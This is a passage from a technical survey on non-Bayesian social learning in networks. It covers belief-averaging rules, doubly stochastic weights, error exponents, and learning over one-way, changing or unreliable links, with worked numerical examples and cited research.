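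In the copying pair, the powers of $W$ alternate between the swap and the identity matrix, and their average tends to the matrix with every entry equal to 1/2. Each agent holds a running tally of log odds, and the two agents swap tallies after every round. Each tally therefore gains a signal from agent 1 in one round and a signal from agent 2 in the next. After 100 rounds, each agent holds a tally of 100 signals, 50 from each agent, with none counted twice. The agents still disagree from round to round, but both become certain of the truth.

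Lalitha and colleagues simulated such a pair with four hypotheses arranged in a square, where agent 1's signals reveal only the column and agent 2's only the row. The pair learned, though less smoothly than an aperiodic one. By the rate formula, it should even learn faster than the paper's aperiodic pair, whose influences are 0.8 and 0.2. The hardest hypothesis to reject has the right column and the wrong row, so only agent 2 can rule it out. Agent 2's influence is 0.5 in the copying pair and 0.2 in the other, so cutting the belief in that hypothesis tenfold should take 12 rounds instead of 30.

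Agents under this rule apply Bayes' rule before they send out their beliefs, so a neighbour receives their latest evidence even if they give their own beliefs no weight. The copying pair learns nothing under the 2012 rule, which orders these steps differently.

Lalitha and colleagues also placed 25 agents in a five-by-five grid, where each averaged only the beliefs of its two to four neighbours. The network is periodic because the agents form two groups, like the black and white squares of a chessboard, and each agent listens only to agents in the other group. Only one agent had informative signals. The others learned fastest when that agent was in the centre and slowest when it was in a corner, as the formula predicts, because an agent in the centre has twice the influence of one in a corner.

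### Which ways of averaging work

Arithmetic and geometric averaging are two of many ways to combine beliefs. In *A Theory of Non-Bayesian Social Learning*, Molavi, Tahbaz-Salehi and Jadbabaie (2017) ask what assumptions about agents would lead them to use either. They assume that agents consider only their neighbours' current beliefs and not earlier ones (imperfect recall), that the names of the states don't matter, and that an agent becomes more confident in a state when a neighbour does.

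With three or more states, each rule follows from one further assumption. If an agent's odds between A and B never depend on what anyone thinks about C, the agent must be averaging log odds. If its probability for A depends only on other agents' probabilities for A, it must be taking an arithmetic average of probabilities, as DeGroot's agents do.

When agents combine beliefs by arithmetic mean, the result can depend on whether they average before or after updating on new evidence. Suppose one agent gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and another gives them 0.05, 0.15 and 0.8. If they average first, A is likelier than B, by 0.325 to 0.225, and remains so when C is then ruled out. If both agents first rule out C and rescale, the mean makes B likelier, by 0.54 to 0.46. The geometric mean favours B by the same odds in either order.

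Molavi and colleagues then look for the features that determine whether a group learns. Their theorems assume that agents always give their own beliefs some weight, so the case for dropping aperiodicity rests on the averaging argument above. One important feature is unanimity, which means that an agent who agrees with all its neighbours keeps the belief they share. In the geometric rule, this requires each agent's weights to sum to 1. If they sum to 1.1, the earliest signals gain a tenth in weight every round and come to dominate, and with positive probability everyone becomes certain of a falsehood. If they sum to 0.9, a signal retains only 35% of its weight after ten rounds, so evidence never accumulates and the agents stay uncertain forever. Anunrojwong and Sothanaphan's agents treat each neighbour's report as independent evidence, which in effect gives everyone they hear a weight of 1.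 Their weights therefore sum to more than 1, and they can become certain of a falsehood.

The other feature is how strongly the rule favours extreme opinions. Consider the power mean,

$$\Big(\sum_j w_{ij}\,\mu_j^{\,\xi}\Big)^{1/\xi},$$

which an agent computes for each state and then rescales. It is the arithmetic mean for $\xi = 1$, the geometric mean as $\xi$ goes to 0, and the harmonic mean for $\xi = -1$. Molavi and colleagues prove that groups always learn if $\xi$ lies between −1 and 1. Above 1 there are groups that never learn, and below −1 there are groups that can become certain of a falsehood.

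The extreme cases explain this. As $\xi$ grows without limit, the power mean becomes the highest probability that any agent holds. Suppose two agents are both 99% sure of state A, and one sees a signal twice as likely in A as in B. Its probability for B drops to 0.5%, but the power mean stays at 1% because the other agent's probability hasn't changed. If the signal had been twice as likely in B, the power mean would have risen to 2%. A nearly certain group therefore responds only to evidence against its belief, so it never becomes quite certain. At the other extreme, the power mean is the lowest probability, so a nearly certain group responds only to evidence for its belief and can get stuck on a falsehood.

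Agents may also give their neighbours less weight over time. Suppose everyone hears everyone, and this weight falls like $1/t^{\alpha}$. An uninformed agent depends on informed neighbours, whose log odds grow in proportion to *t*, so its own log odds gain about $t^{1-\alpha}$ in round *t*. The sum of these gains is infinite only if $\alpha$ is at most 2. Molavi and colleagues show that for $\alpha$ between 1 and 2 the group learns, but its log odds grow only like $t^{2-\alpha}$. Above 2, some agents can stay uncertain forever. In a sparser network, where evidence must pass through more people, this limit on $\alpha$ falls towards 1.

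### Groups that mix rules

Real groups are unlikely to agree on a method of averaging. Oukaci, Rodríguez Farrés and Cerquides (2026), in *Non-Bayesian Social Learning with Heterogeneous and Time-Varying Aggregation Rules*, let each agent use its own rule and change it from round to round. They prove that everybody still learns the truth if the links are fixed and strongly connected, every agent starts with a positive probability on every state, and each rule satisfies unanimity and the curvature limits. Agents must also keep some weight on themselves, and their attention to neighbours must not fade as fast as $1/t$. The proof relies on every such rule being exactly a weighted average of log odds, with weights that sum to 1 but shift with the beliefs. The schedule of rules has to be fixed in advance, though, so the theorem doesn't cover an agent who starts trusting a neighbour because that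 neighbour was right.

How agents mix beliefs does affect whose knowledge determines the speed of learning. With arithmetic averaging, an uninformed agent who keeps 90% of its weight on its own belief retains at least 90% of its probability for a false state each round, so cutting that probability tenfold takes at least 22 rounds, however strong the other agents' evidence is. Any agent that gives weight to this agent's belief takes on part of that probability, so its own probability for the false state can't shrink faster in the long run. Oukaci and colleagues find that if agents also give their neighbours less weight over time, one uninformed agent can keep the whole group from learning at an exponential rate.

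With harmonic averaging, by contrast, an agent's probability for a state can't exceed, before rescaling, any neighbour's probability divided by the weight on that neighbour. An agent that gives an expert a weight of 0.1 can hold at most ten times the expert's probability for a falsehood, so the agent's probability goes to zero if the expert's does. Among the power means that Oukaci and colleagues consider, the harmonic mean has the best guaranteed learning speed. But no rule can learn faster than an imaginary agent who receives, in every round, whichever of the group's signals points most strongly to the truth.

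### When agents also share how they read the evidence

So far every agent has known how likely its signals are in each state, which is a strong assumption for people reading hospital statistics. In *Contagious Misinterpretations*, Rodríguez Farrés and Cerquides (2026) let agents share their interpretations of the evidence as well as their beliefs, with the interpretations passing through a second network that has its own weights. In each round, an agent takes geometric means of its neighbours' interpretations and of their beliefs, then applies Bayes' rule to its new signal using the averaged interpretation. Agents never check an interpretation against the data. The interpretations converge to a common one, which is closest to those of the agents with the most influence in the second network. The group then becomes certain of whichever hypothesis best fits its signals under that common interpretation,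 even if that hypothesis is false.

The running example is a vaccine. In one version, two communities have each vaccinated 70% of their people, and in both, 40% of severe cases occur among the vaccinated, which means the vaccine prevents about 71% of severe disease. Community 1 expects vaccinated people to make up 30% of severe cases if the vaccine works and 70% if it doesn't, so it correctly concludes that the vaccine works. Community 2 is more demanding and expects 5% if the vaccine works and 80% if it doesn't. Under these expectations, a vaccinated case is 16 times as likely if the vaccine fails, while an unvaccinated case is only about 5 times as likely if it works. With 40% of severe cases among the vaccinated, Community 2 would conclude on its own that the vaccine doesn't work.

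The conclusion the two reach together depends on which community leads in each network. In both rows of the table, the leading community has 90% of the influence.

| Leads on beliefs | Leads on readings | Verdict if they share only beliefs | Verdict if they also share readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Community 2 | Community 1 | Doesn't work | Works |
| Community 1 | Community 2 | Works | Doesn't work |

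In the second row, a community that read its own data correctly abandons the truth only because it adopts a stricter idea of what success looks like, even though nobody has given it false data. Rodríguez Farrés and Cerquides also prove that sharing readings can't improve the outcome if every agent starts with an accurate reading of its own data under the true hypothesis and the agents could learn by sharing beliefs alone. Sharing readings can make the outcome worse when the agents observe different data, because no single reading fits all of it. In these cases the group becomes unanimous and its confidence grows exponentially, just as it would if it were right.

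They assume that both networks are primitive. By the averaging argument, beliefs don't seem to need this, since new signals keep arriving, but readings do, because they get no new input after the start. For example, two communities that each fully adopted the other's reading would keep swapping readings forever.

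## What do doubly stochastic weights add to speed and accuracy?

A fixed group that keeps receiving evidence can learn the truth with any strongly connected weights, doubly stochastic or not. Doubly stochastic weights can reduce how often agents choose the wrong hypothesis while they are learning, but the rejection rate doesn't measure this.

### Rejecting a falsehood and choosing the truth

Suppose that an agent who has to act after *t* rounds picks the hypothesis it finds most probable. Its error probability $p_i(t)$ is the chance that this hypothesis is false. In the groups below it shrinks exponentially, and Matta and colleagues define the **error exponent** *E* by

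$$p_i(t) = e^{-Et + o(t)},$$

where $o(t)$ stands for terms that become negligible next to *t*. The rejection rate describes how fast a false belief fades in a typical run. The error exponent describes how fast the runs that lead to a wrong choice become rare.

Suppose the agents in the earlier star of four average log odds, and only the hub gets informative signals, with a divergence of *D* between two hypotheses. The hub's influence is 0.4 under equal-neighbour weights and 0.25 under Metropolis weights, so the rejection rates are 0.4*D* and 0.25*D*. By this measure the Metropolis star is much slower, though a hub that ignored the leaves would be faster than both, with a rate of *D*.

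Yet all three have the same error exponent. If the agents start with even odds, everyone in the Metropolis star always holds exactly a quarter of the log odds that the hub would have reached alone. The sign is the same, so every agent makes the same choice as the lone hub. In the equal-neighbour star the share is 0.4, apart from small deviations for the latest signals, which don't affect the exponent.

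The same reasoning applies to the two seven-agent rings, which rejected false states at different speeds. Only one agent can expose each false state, so changing that agent's influence just rescales the relevant evidence, and the two rings have the same error exponent.

### Paradoxes of the rejection rate

Scala and colleagues argue that the rejection rate is not a valid measure of performance. An agent can multiply its rejection rate by any number *b* by raising its probabilities to the power *b* and rescaling them. With *b* = 2, probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 become 0.94 and 0.06. The ranking of the hypotheses stays the same, so the agent makes the same mistakes with more confidence.

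Several paradoxes follow. With a large enough *b*, agents who record only whether each measurement exceeds some threshold, discarding most of their data, still achieve a higher rejection rate than a central observer who applies Bayes' rule to all the original measurements. The exact Bayesian posterior also has a lower rejection rate than infinitely many distorted versions of itself. Since the rejection rate is a weighted mean of the agents' divergences, a group maximises it by giving all the influence to its best-informed member and discarding everybody else's evidence.

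The rejection rate is a long-run average, so it does not measure how much beliefs vary along the way. Scala and colleagues simulated agents with one-bit data and inflated beliefs. The agents' belief in the truth overtook the optimal rule's after about 25 rounds in one run and about 130 in another. Before that, the agents were sometimes almost certain of the false hypothesis in rounds when the optimal rule chose correctly.

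The choice of measure has affected comparisons between learning rules. Earlier researchers favoured a rule in which agents pass on the lowest belief in their neighbourhood, because it has a higher rejection rate than geometric averaging. How often agents make errors is a better measure. In simulations with three hypotheses, Scala and colleagues found that agents using the lowest-belief rule made more errors than those using geometric averaging in essentially every round. Arithmetic averaging also did worse than geometric averaging.

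An agent's confidence still matters if, say, it acts only when it is 99% confident. But then its belief should be close to the correct posterior, and a higher rejection rate does not always bring it closer. Geometric averaging with doubly stochastic weights leaves agents underconfident. If four agents weight everyone equally, each holds a quarter of the correct log odds, so evidence that justifies odds of a million to one leaves them at about 32 to 1.

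### Matching an observer who sees everything

A central observer who receives every agent's signals makes the fewest errors. If the signals are independent, this observer adds up all the agents' log likelihood ratios with equal weight and chooses by the sign of the total, after allowing for the prior. Under primitive doubly stochastic weights, every entry of $W^k$ tends to $1/n$, so each agent ends up with $1/n$ of the observer's total, except that signals from the last few rounds are weighted unevenly. The number of these recent signals doesn't grow with $t$, so the agent's error exponent equals the observer's.

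Huang and Wang (2024), in *On the Price of Decentralization in Decentralized Detection*, prove this for independent signals, whatever their distributions under two hypotheses. With normally distributed signals that have the same variance under both hypotheses, we can calculate the exponent for any primitive weights. An agent's log odds gain $\sum_j s_j D_j$ per round on average, with variance $2\sum_j s_j^2 D_j$. The chance that a normal variable with mean $mt$ and variance $vt$ falls below zero shrinks like $e^{-tm^2/2v}$, so

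$$E = \frac{\big(\sum_j s_j D_j\big)^2}{4\sum_j s_j^2 D_j}.$$

Doubling every influence would leave this unchanged. It is largest when all informed agents have equal influence, and then it is $\frac14\sum_j D_j$, the central observer's exponent. For the star of four:

| Who gets informative signals | Weights | Rejection rate | Error exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hub only | Equal-neighbour | 0.40*D* | 0.25*D* |
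| Hub only | Metropolis | 0.25*D* | 0.25*D* |
| All four, divergence *D* each | Equal-neighbour | *D* | 0.89*D* |
| All four, divergence *D* each | Metropolis | *D* | *D* |

When everyone is informed, the two sets of weights have the same rejection rate, but unequal influence lowers the error exponent. The reduction is small with four agents. In an equal-neighbour star of 100 agents, the hub has a third of the influence, and the exponent is 2.1*D*, compared with 25*D* for the observer. In the long run, the star therefore needs almost twelve times as many rounds to reach the same accuracy.

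Better-informed agents do not need more influence here, unlike in the canoe example, where the best influence was proportional to precision. The agents in that example exchanged readings, and a reading of 62 kg does not show how accurate the scale is. Log odds already reflect accuracy, because a more accurate instrument moves them further, so giving its owner extra influence would count the accuracy twice.

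Groups whose weights are not doubly stochastic can avoid this loss by changing how they process their signals. In the rule that Huang and Wang study, agent *j* raises the likelihood of each new signal to the power $1/s_j$ before updating. This multiplies its log likelihood ratio by $1/s_j$, which cancels the factor $s_j$ that the network then applies. In the equal-neighbour star, the powers are 2.5 for the hub and 5 for each leaf. Only the ratio of the powers affects the exponent, so the hub could also use its signals normally while each leaf counts every signal twice.

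Each agent then has to know its own influence, at least up to a common factor. Huang and Wang let the agents estimate it with the same arithmetic as push-sum's companion numbers, with each agent splitting its number in proportion to its own weights. In the star, the hub holds 1.75 after one round and 1.56 after two, and each leaf holds 0.75 and then 0.81. These numbers converge to 1.6 and 0.8, which have the right ratio. The method requires that messages can travel both ways along each link.

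Huang and Wang simulated 1,000 random networks of 50 agents in which a few agents had many links. Over 75 rounds, the corrected rule's error probability fell much faster than the original's, and agents who estimated their influence as they went did nearly as well as agents who knew it from the start. Huang and Wang conjecture, but do not prove, that continuous estimation achieves the best exponent.

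Aperiodicity also matters more for accuracy than for learning. In a network with period *d*, an agent's log odds contain only one in *d* of the group's signals at any time, so the error exponent falls to $1/d$ of the observer's. The copying pair therefore has half the observer's error exponent, although it has the same rejection rate as a pair who weight each other equally.

### The gap that remains

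Two groups with the same error exponent can still differ in how often they err, because the $o(t)$ term can include a constant factor. Huang and Wang show that, in the long run, an agent's error probability under the corrected rule is at most a fixed multiple of the observer's. Their proof assumes that no single signal is too decisive and that the weights are reversible, meaning that $s_i w_{ij} = s_j w_{ji}$ for every pair. The bound on the multiple grows with $\rho/(1-\rho)$, where $\rho$ is the second-largest eigenvalue magnitude, and is larger for agents with little influence. Since this is only an upper bound, their result left open whether the true multiple might be 1.

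Scala and colleagues settle this for two hypotheses and normally distributed signals that are independent and have equal variances under both. They derive the exact limit

$$\frac{p_i(t)}{p^*(t)} \to e^{\varepsilon_i}\cosh\!\left(\frac{\xi - \xi_{\text{net}}/\alpha}{2}\right), \qquad \varepsilon_i = \frac14\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\sum_j\left(\frac{[W^k]_{ij}}{s_j} - 1\right)^2 D_j,$$

where $p^*$ is the observer's error probability. The first factor comes from the network. It compares the weight that agent *i* gives to a signal of agent *j*'s after *k* rounds of averaging with the weight that signal will have in the end. The second factor comes from the starting beliefs. Here $\xi$ is the true prior log odds, $\xi_{\text{net}}$ is the influence-weighted mean of the agents' initial log odds, and $\alpha$ is $1/n$ for ordinary geometric averaging with doubly stochastic weights and 1 for the corrected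 rule.

Take two agents who each keep a weight of 0.75 on themselves and give 0.25 to the other, with divergences of 1.2 each. After one round of averaging, an agent gives its own signal 1.5 times its final weight and the other's signal 0.5 times, a deviation of 0.5 either way. The deviation halves with each further round, so its squares add up to 0.25 + 0.0625 + … = 1/3 for each agent's signals. Then

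$$\varepsilon = \tfrac14 \times 2 \times \tfrac13 \times 1.2 = 0.2,$$

and the network factor is $e^{0.2} = 1.22$. However long the pair goes on, each agent errs about 22% more often than the observer. This happens although the pair is fully connected. If both agents split their weight equally, every entry of $W^k$ equals 1/2 from the first round and the factor is 1. The same is true for any fully connected group with uniform weights.

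Suppose the true prior favours one hypothesis by 3 to 1, and both agents start from these odds. Averaging halves the strength of the evidence but leaves the prior at full strength, so the pair in effect counts the prior twice. The second factor becomes $\cosh(\tfrac12\ln 3) = 1.15$, and the total gap is 1.41. The agents can remove the extra 15% by both starting from weaker odds of $\sqrt3$ to 1, or about 1.73 to 1. The corrected rule doesn't need this adjustment.

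This effect grows quickly with the size of the group. In a simulation with ten agents and a prior of 0.65 against 0.35, starting every agent from the correct prior multiplied their error probability by 8.1, according to the formula. For agents who didn't know the prior and started from even odds, the factor was only 1.05.

Scala and colleagues call the gap irreducible. This is true of the ratio of the error probabilities, but the probabilities themselves still go to zero. Huang and Wang point out that a constant factor amounts to a fixed delay. For the pair above, the observer's error probability is multiplied by about $e^{-0.6}$ each round, so the network factor delays the observer by a third of a round, and the prior adds about a quarter of a round.

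Slow networks have longer delays. In a ring where each agent weights itself and its two neighbours equally and all signals are equally informative, the formula gives a delay of 7.5 rounds for 10 agents and about 1,190 for 100. The longer delay matters only when the evidence is very weak. Even with a divergence of 0.01 per signal, an observer who saw all 100 agents' signals would have an error probability below one in $10^{100}$ after 1,190 rounds, and the agents' own errors would be too rare to notice long before the limit applied.

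### How long the start can last

Exponents and limiting ratios don't show how many rounds it takes for them to become a good guide. Nedić, Olshevsky and Uribe (2015), in *Fast Convergence Rates for Distributed Non-Bayesian Learning*, give a guarantee that holds after finitely many rounds. Their agents use geometric averaging with doubly stochastic weights and always keep some weight on themselves. With any chosen probability short of certainty, from some round onwards every agent's belief in every false hypothesis is at most

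$$e^{-Kt/2 \,+\, C},$$

where *K* is the mean of the agents' divergences for the false hypothesis that is hardest to reject. The rate $K/2$ is half the rejection rate and doesn't depend on how the agents are linked. The network enters through *C*, which sets how long the guarantee is empty, because the bound is above 1 until $t$ reaches $2C/K$.

If the agents start with uniform beliefs, *C* is proportional to $\ln n/(1-\lambda)$, where $\lambda$ is a bound on how slowly the network mixes beliefs. Nedić and colleagues use "lazy" Metropolis weights, in which each agent keeps half its weight and spreads the other half by the Metropolis rule. For these, $1-\lambda$ shrinks no faster than $1/n^2$, so the wait grows at most like $n^2\ln n$. Going from 10 agents to 100 can multiply it by 200. The delay calculated for the ring also grows with the square of the number of agents, so the $n^2$ growth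 does occur in some networks.

Memory helps, as it did for plain agreement. In a second rule, each agent also uses the beliefs and signals from one round earlier. The wait then grows like $n\ln n$, so ten times as many agents need only about 20 times as long. This rule requires fixed, two-way links, and every agent must know an upper bound on the number of agents that is not too far above the true number.

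The guarantee covers every network of a given size and is very conservative. If ten agents use the memory rule, *K* is 0.5, and no hypothesis gives any possible signal a probability below 1/4, the bound on the false beliefs drops below 1 only after about 9,200 rounds. The bound is more useful for showing how the wait scales than for predicting its length.

### Comparing weight matrices

A doubly stochastic matrix guarantees the best exponent, but it can have a larger constant factor than a matrix that isn't doubly stochastic. Scala and colleagues compared three matrices for ten agents with equally informative signals. The first used Metropolis weights on two-way links. For the other two, they removed one link and made the links around a loop of five agents one-way. The second matrix used Metropolis weights on this new network. The third gave every link the same small weight, which on this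 network made the matrix doubly stochastic. The table shows the network factor $e^{\varepsilon_i}$ for a central agent and a peripheral one.

| Links | Weights | Doubly stochastic? | Central agent | Peripheral agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-way | Metropolis | Yes | 1.04 | 1.47 |
| Partly one-way | Metropolis | No | 1.12 | 1.36 |
| Partly one-way | Same weight on every link | Yes | 1.29 | 2.54 |

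The figures in the second row apply only if the agents correct their likelihoods for influence. Without this correction, their exponent is too low, and the ratio of their error probability to the observer's grows without limit. With it, both agents do better than under the doubly stochastic matrix on the same links, and the peripheral agent does better even than in the original network, which had more links. Scala and colleagues warn that these examples can't show which weights are best in general, since a better choice of weight would have improved the equal-weight rule.

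Hu, Bordignon and colleagues (2022), in *Optimal Aggregation Strategies for Social Learning over Graphs*, tested more matrices in a setting where the truth may change. Their agents gradually forget old evidence. Each raises its previous belief to the power $1-\delta$ and the likelihood of its new signal to the power $\delta$, a small number called the step size, and then takes the usual geometric average. Because old evidence fades, the error probability settles at a positive level instead of going to zero. That level shrinks roughly like $e^{-\Phi/\delta}$ as $\delta$ gets smaller, so the exponent $\Phi$ is a rate in $1/\delta$, not a rate per round.

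Hu and colleagues prove that every doubly stochastic matrix achieves the largest possible $\Phi$ if the agents have accurate models of their signals. They then simulated ten agents with three hypotheses on a random network. Five doubly stochastic matrices all had an exponent of 0.0447, while five random row-stochastic ones had exponents between 0.0329 and 0.0392. At a step size of 0.01, the exponents alone imply an error probability of about 1.1% for the doubly stochastic matrices and 2.0% to 3.7% for the others.

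The extra accuracy didn't slow the agents down. When the true hypothesis changed during the simulation, they took about the same time to adapt with all ten matrices. For hypotheses that are hard to tell apart, Hu and colleagues derive an approximate adaptation time that depends on the step size but not on the matrix.

Doubly stochastic weights lose this advantage when some agents' signals are noisier than they realise. Suppose signals are normally distributed, and agent *j*'s signals contain extra noise whose variance is $r_j$ times the variance it assumes. Hu and colleagues show that agent *j*'s best influence is proportional to $1/(1+r_j)$. If the leaves of the star each have $r_j = 1$ and the hub has no extra noise, equal-neighbour weights produce the best influences. If agents knew about their extra noise, they would include it in their likelihoods, and equal influence would be best again.

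The weights can determine which hypothesis the group settles on when none fits every agent's data. Nedić and colleagues define the goal as finding the hypothesis with the smallest total divergence from all the agents' data, and doubly stochastic weights lead the group there by giving every agent equal influence. Suppose hypothesis A has a divergence of 0.1 from agent 1's data and 0.5 from agent 2's, while B has 0.3 and 0.2. The totals are 0.6 for A and 0.5 for B, so with equal influence both agents settle on B. If agent 1 has 80% of the influence, the weighted averages are 0.18 for A and 0.28 for B, and both agents become certain of A.

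## What if links change, fail or run only one way?

The groups compared so far kept the same links in every round, and every agent could influence every other. But people miss meetings, transmitters fail, and a newsreader reaches thousands of viewers but hears from almost none of them.

### Listening without being heard

In the one-way pair from the first section, which comes from Jadbabaie and colleagues, the perfectly informed agent 1 never learns the true state, because its weight of 0.2 on the uninformed agent 2 keeps its probability for the false state at 0.1. If the true state always produces heads and the false one always tails, after a thousand heads in a row agent 1 still gives tails a one-in-ten chance on the next toss. A smaller positive weight on agent 2 lowers this probability, but not to zero.

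Any link back makes the pair strongly connected, so both agents learn. If agent 2 gives agent 1 a weight of just 0.01, though, their belief in the false state takes about 290 rounds to fall tenfold.

Geometric averaging works for the pair only because agent 1's signals are conclusive, so its zero survives the averaging. If the signals are informative but not conclusive, with a divergence of $D$, agent 1 gains one new signal in each round and then loses a fifth of its log odds. Starting from even odds, its log odds eventually fluctuate around $4D$ instead of growing without limit.

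*Social Learning over Weakly-Connected Graphs* (Salami, Ying and Sayed, 2016) extends the analysis to whole networks in which some groups only send, like celebrities who don't read their followers' posts, and others receive but are never heard by the senders. Each sending group is strongly connected internally and learns its own truth, which may differ from the truth for the receivers. An agent who refuses to update acts as a sending group with one member.

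Take three towns that each want to know which of three pollutants, A, B or C, is in their own water. The answers are A for town 1, B for town 2 and C for town 3. Towns 1 and 2 listen to nobody, while town 3 gives them weights of 0.1 and 0.2 and keeps 0.7. If town 3's own tests can't tell the pollutants apart, then its probability $p$ for A must end up satisfying $p = 0.1 + 0.7p$, so $p = 1/3$. It gives B the other 2/3 and gives C, the right answer, nothing. In general, the receivers' final beliefs are

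$$x_R = (I - W_{RR})^{-1} W_{RS}\, x_S,$$

where $x_S$ holds the senders' final beliefs, $W_{RS}$ the weights that receivers give senders, and $W_{RR}$ the weights they give one another. Receivers with different weights settle on different mixtures. A fourth town that split its weight equally between towns 1 and 3 would give A a probability of 2/3, so the disagreement between the two receivers would be permanent. One-way influence does no harm if every sender's truth is also the receivers' truth, because the receivers then learn it.

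The formula assumes that the receivers' own signals can't show the senders' answers to be wrong for them. Salami and colleagues also consider a town 3 whose test comes up positive with probability 0.4 for A, 0.3 for B and 0.8 for C. Its belief never settles. A belief can settle only if it would be the same after a positive test as after a negative one, which requires every pollutant still in contention to make a positive equally likely. Towns 1 and 2 keep both A and B in contention forever, and a positive is more likely under A than under B. Town 3's probability for C rises and falls with its test results and, in the long run, can't exceed 0.7. Salami and colleagues show that a receiver can reduce these swings by giving its own signals less weight, which can restore the senders' full control over its belief.

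### Links that come and go

A group can agree even if its network is never connected in any single round. Suppose the three people at the lake start with readings of 30, 18 and 12 metres. Agents 1 and 2 meet in odd rounds, agents 2 and 3 meet in even rounds, and each pair that meets splits the difference. The beliefs go to (24, 24, 12), then (24, 18, 18), (21, 21, 18) and (21, 19.5, 19.5), and eventually converge to 20.

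The general result came from a model of moving particles that each turn towards the average heading of their current neighbours. Bolouki and Malhamé recount in *Ergodicity and Class-Ergodicity of Balanced Asymmetric Stochastic Chains* that Jadbabaie, Lin and Morse proved that the headings converge exponentially fast if time divides into windows of bounded length and the links within each window together connect all the particles. Luc Moreau later extended the idea to one-way links, where it is enough that in every window some agent's belief can reach all the others.

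The overlap argument still works if every agent always keeps some weight on itself, no positive weight is below $\delta$, and the links in each window of $B$ rounds together form a strongly connected network. In each window, an agent's opening belief reaches at least one new agent until it has reached everyone, and every agent it has reached keeps some weight on it. After $n-1$ windows, every agent's belief puts a weight of at least $\delta^{(n-1)B}$ on every opening belief, so the gap between the highest and lowest beliefs has shrunk by at least a fixed factor.

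Without the self-weights, this can fail even if every round's network is primitive. Huang, Heidergott and Lindner (2019), in *Naïve learning in social networks with random communication*, give an example with three agents. In odd rounds, agent 1 averages all three beliefs, agent 2 copies agent 1 and agent 3 copies agent 2. In even rounds, agent 1 copies agent 2, agent 2 copies agent 3 and agent 3 averages all three. Either network alone would produce agreement. But when they alternate, agents 2 and 3 copy the beliefs of agents 1 and 2 in each odd round, and agents 1 and 2 copy them back in the next. If agents 1 and 2 start at 30 and 18, they return to those values after every even round.

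Changing links also affect what a group agrees on. Doubly stochastic matrices keep the mean fixed even when they change from round to round, so any agreement must be on the plain mean, whatever their order. That is why the lake group reached 20. Other matrices make the order matter. Parasnis, Franceschetti and Touri (2020), in *Non-Bayesian Social Learning on Random Digraphs with Aperiodically Varying Network Connectivity*, describe two agents who take turns moving halfway towards each other:

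$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 1/2 & 1/2 \end{pmatrix} \qquad \begin{pmatrix} 1/2 & 1/2 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

If agent 2 updates first, beliefs of 30 and 18 become 30 and 24, then 27 and 24, and converge to 26. If agent 1 updates first, they converge to 22. The agent who is heard first gets two thirds of the influence, although both agents listen equally in the long run.

### Weights that fade

Two agents can talk in every round and still never agree, if they take less and less notice of each other. Suppose each gives the other a weight of $a(t)$ in round $t$, always below one half. Each round multiplies the difference between them by $1 - 2a(t)$, so after $T$ rounds the remaining share is

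$$\prod_{t=1}^{T} \big(1 - 2a(t)\big),$$

which goes to zero if and only if the sum of the $a(t)$ is infinite. With $a(t) = 1/(2(t+1))$, the sum diverges and the product is $1/(T+1)$, so the agents slowly agree. With $a(t) = 1/(2(t+1)^2)$, the sum is finite and the product tends to 1/2. Agents who start at 30 and 18 end at 27 and 21. The weights are doubly stochastic in every round and the pair is always fully connected, but neither fact helps.

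Learning from new evidence can fail for the same reason. Suppose an uninformed agent averages probabilities arithmetically and gives an expert a weight of $1/(t+1)^2$. Even if the expert soon becomes certain of the truth, the agent keeps at least half of its original belief in the falsehood. With geometric averaging, learning can still succeed when weights fade somewhat faster, as the earlier limits on $\alpha$ showed.

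Bolouki and Malhamé report an exact test, due to Behrouz Touri and Angelia Nedić, that covers both fading and oscillation. For any sequence of equal-sized sets of agents, one per round, the test adds up the weight that crosses between each round's set and the outside of the next round's set. If the total over all time is finite for even one sequence, some starting beliefs never lead to agreement. For doubly stochastic matrices, if the total is infinite for every sequence, all starting beliefs lead to agreement. Keeping the set fixed at agent 1 gives the sum of $2a(t)$, as above. Alternating between agent 1 and agent 2 gives a total of zero for the copying pair, which shows that the pair can fail to agree. Bolouki and Malhamé extend the test to matrices that only roughly balance what groups give and receive. They also show that when some links fade too fast, such a network can split into groups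 that each reach their own consensus.

### Doubly stochastic in every round, or only on average

Let the two agents who take turns toss a coin in each round to decide which of them moves halfway. The average of the two matrices is

$$\begin{pmatrix} 3/4 & 1/4 \\ 1/4 & 3/4 \end{pmatrix},$$

which is doubly stochastic, and used in every round it would bring 30 and 18 to 24. The coin-tossing pair reaches 24 only on average. If agent 2 moves first, agent 1's influence is somewhere above one half, and otherwise it is below. The second toss settles which half of that range it falls in, and so on, so the tosses work like the binary digits of a random number. Agent 1's influence is therefore equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the consensus anywhere between 18 and 30. The earliest tosses matter most.

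More generally, if rounds are independent and the average matrix is primitive and doubly stochastic, each agent's influence is $1/n$ on average. When the readings are independent with variance $\sigma^2$, and the links don't depend on them, the error of the consensus has variance

$$\sigma^2\Big(\frac{1}{n} + \sum_i \mathrm{Var}(s_i)\Big).$$

The second term is the price of being doubly stochastic only on average, and it ranges from small to ruinous.

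If a random pair meets in each round and both move to their midpoint, every matrix is symmetric, every influence is exactly $1/n$, and the group loses no accuracy compared with the plain average of the opening readings. Suppose instead that one random agent copies a random neighbour outright in each round, in a connected network where everyone has $d$ neighbours. Each of agent $j$'s $d$ neighbours copies it with probability $1/d$ when chosen, so the average matrix is doubly stochastic here too. But copying never creates a new number, so the opening readings disappear one by one until only one is left. Each reading is equally likely to survive, and the group's error is the error of a single reading, however many agents there are.

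*Collective Intelligence in Dynamic Networks* (Mudekereza, 2025) analyses an intermediate case. Agents form a one-way ring, and in every round each splits its weight between itself and the next agent at a uniformly random point. The agents' influences then follow a Dirichlet distribution, from which the error can be calculated. The table assumes 100 agents whose readings are typically off by 6 metres.

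| What happens in a round | Doubly stochastic | Typical error of the consensus | Wise as the group grows? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A random pair moves to its midpoint | In every round | 0.6 m | Yes |
| Each agent in a ring splits its weight at random | On average | 0.73 m | Yes |
| A random agent copies a random neighbour | On average | 6 m | No |

### Learning over unreliable links

A group can learn the truth despite long gaps in communication if evidence keeps arriving. Suppose two agents have a one-in-two chance of meeting in each round and average their beliefs equally when they do. On average, it takes about 2,000 rounds for ten in a row to pass without a meeting, and longer gaps will follow, so no fixed number of rounds is guaranteed to include a meeting. Parasnis and colleagues prove that groups like this still learn under the 2012 rule if the agents can together rule out every false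 state and at least one starts with some belief in the truth.

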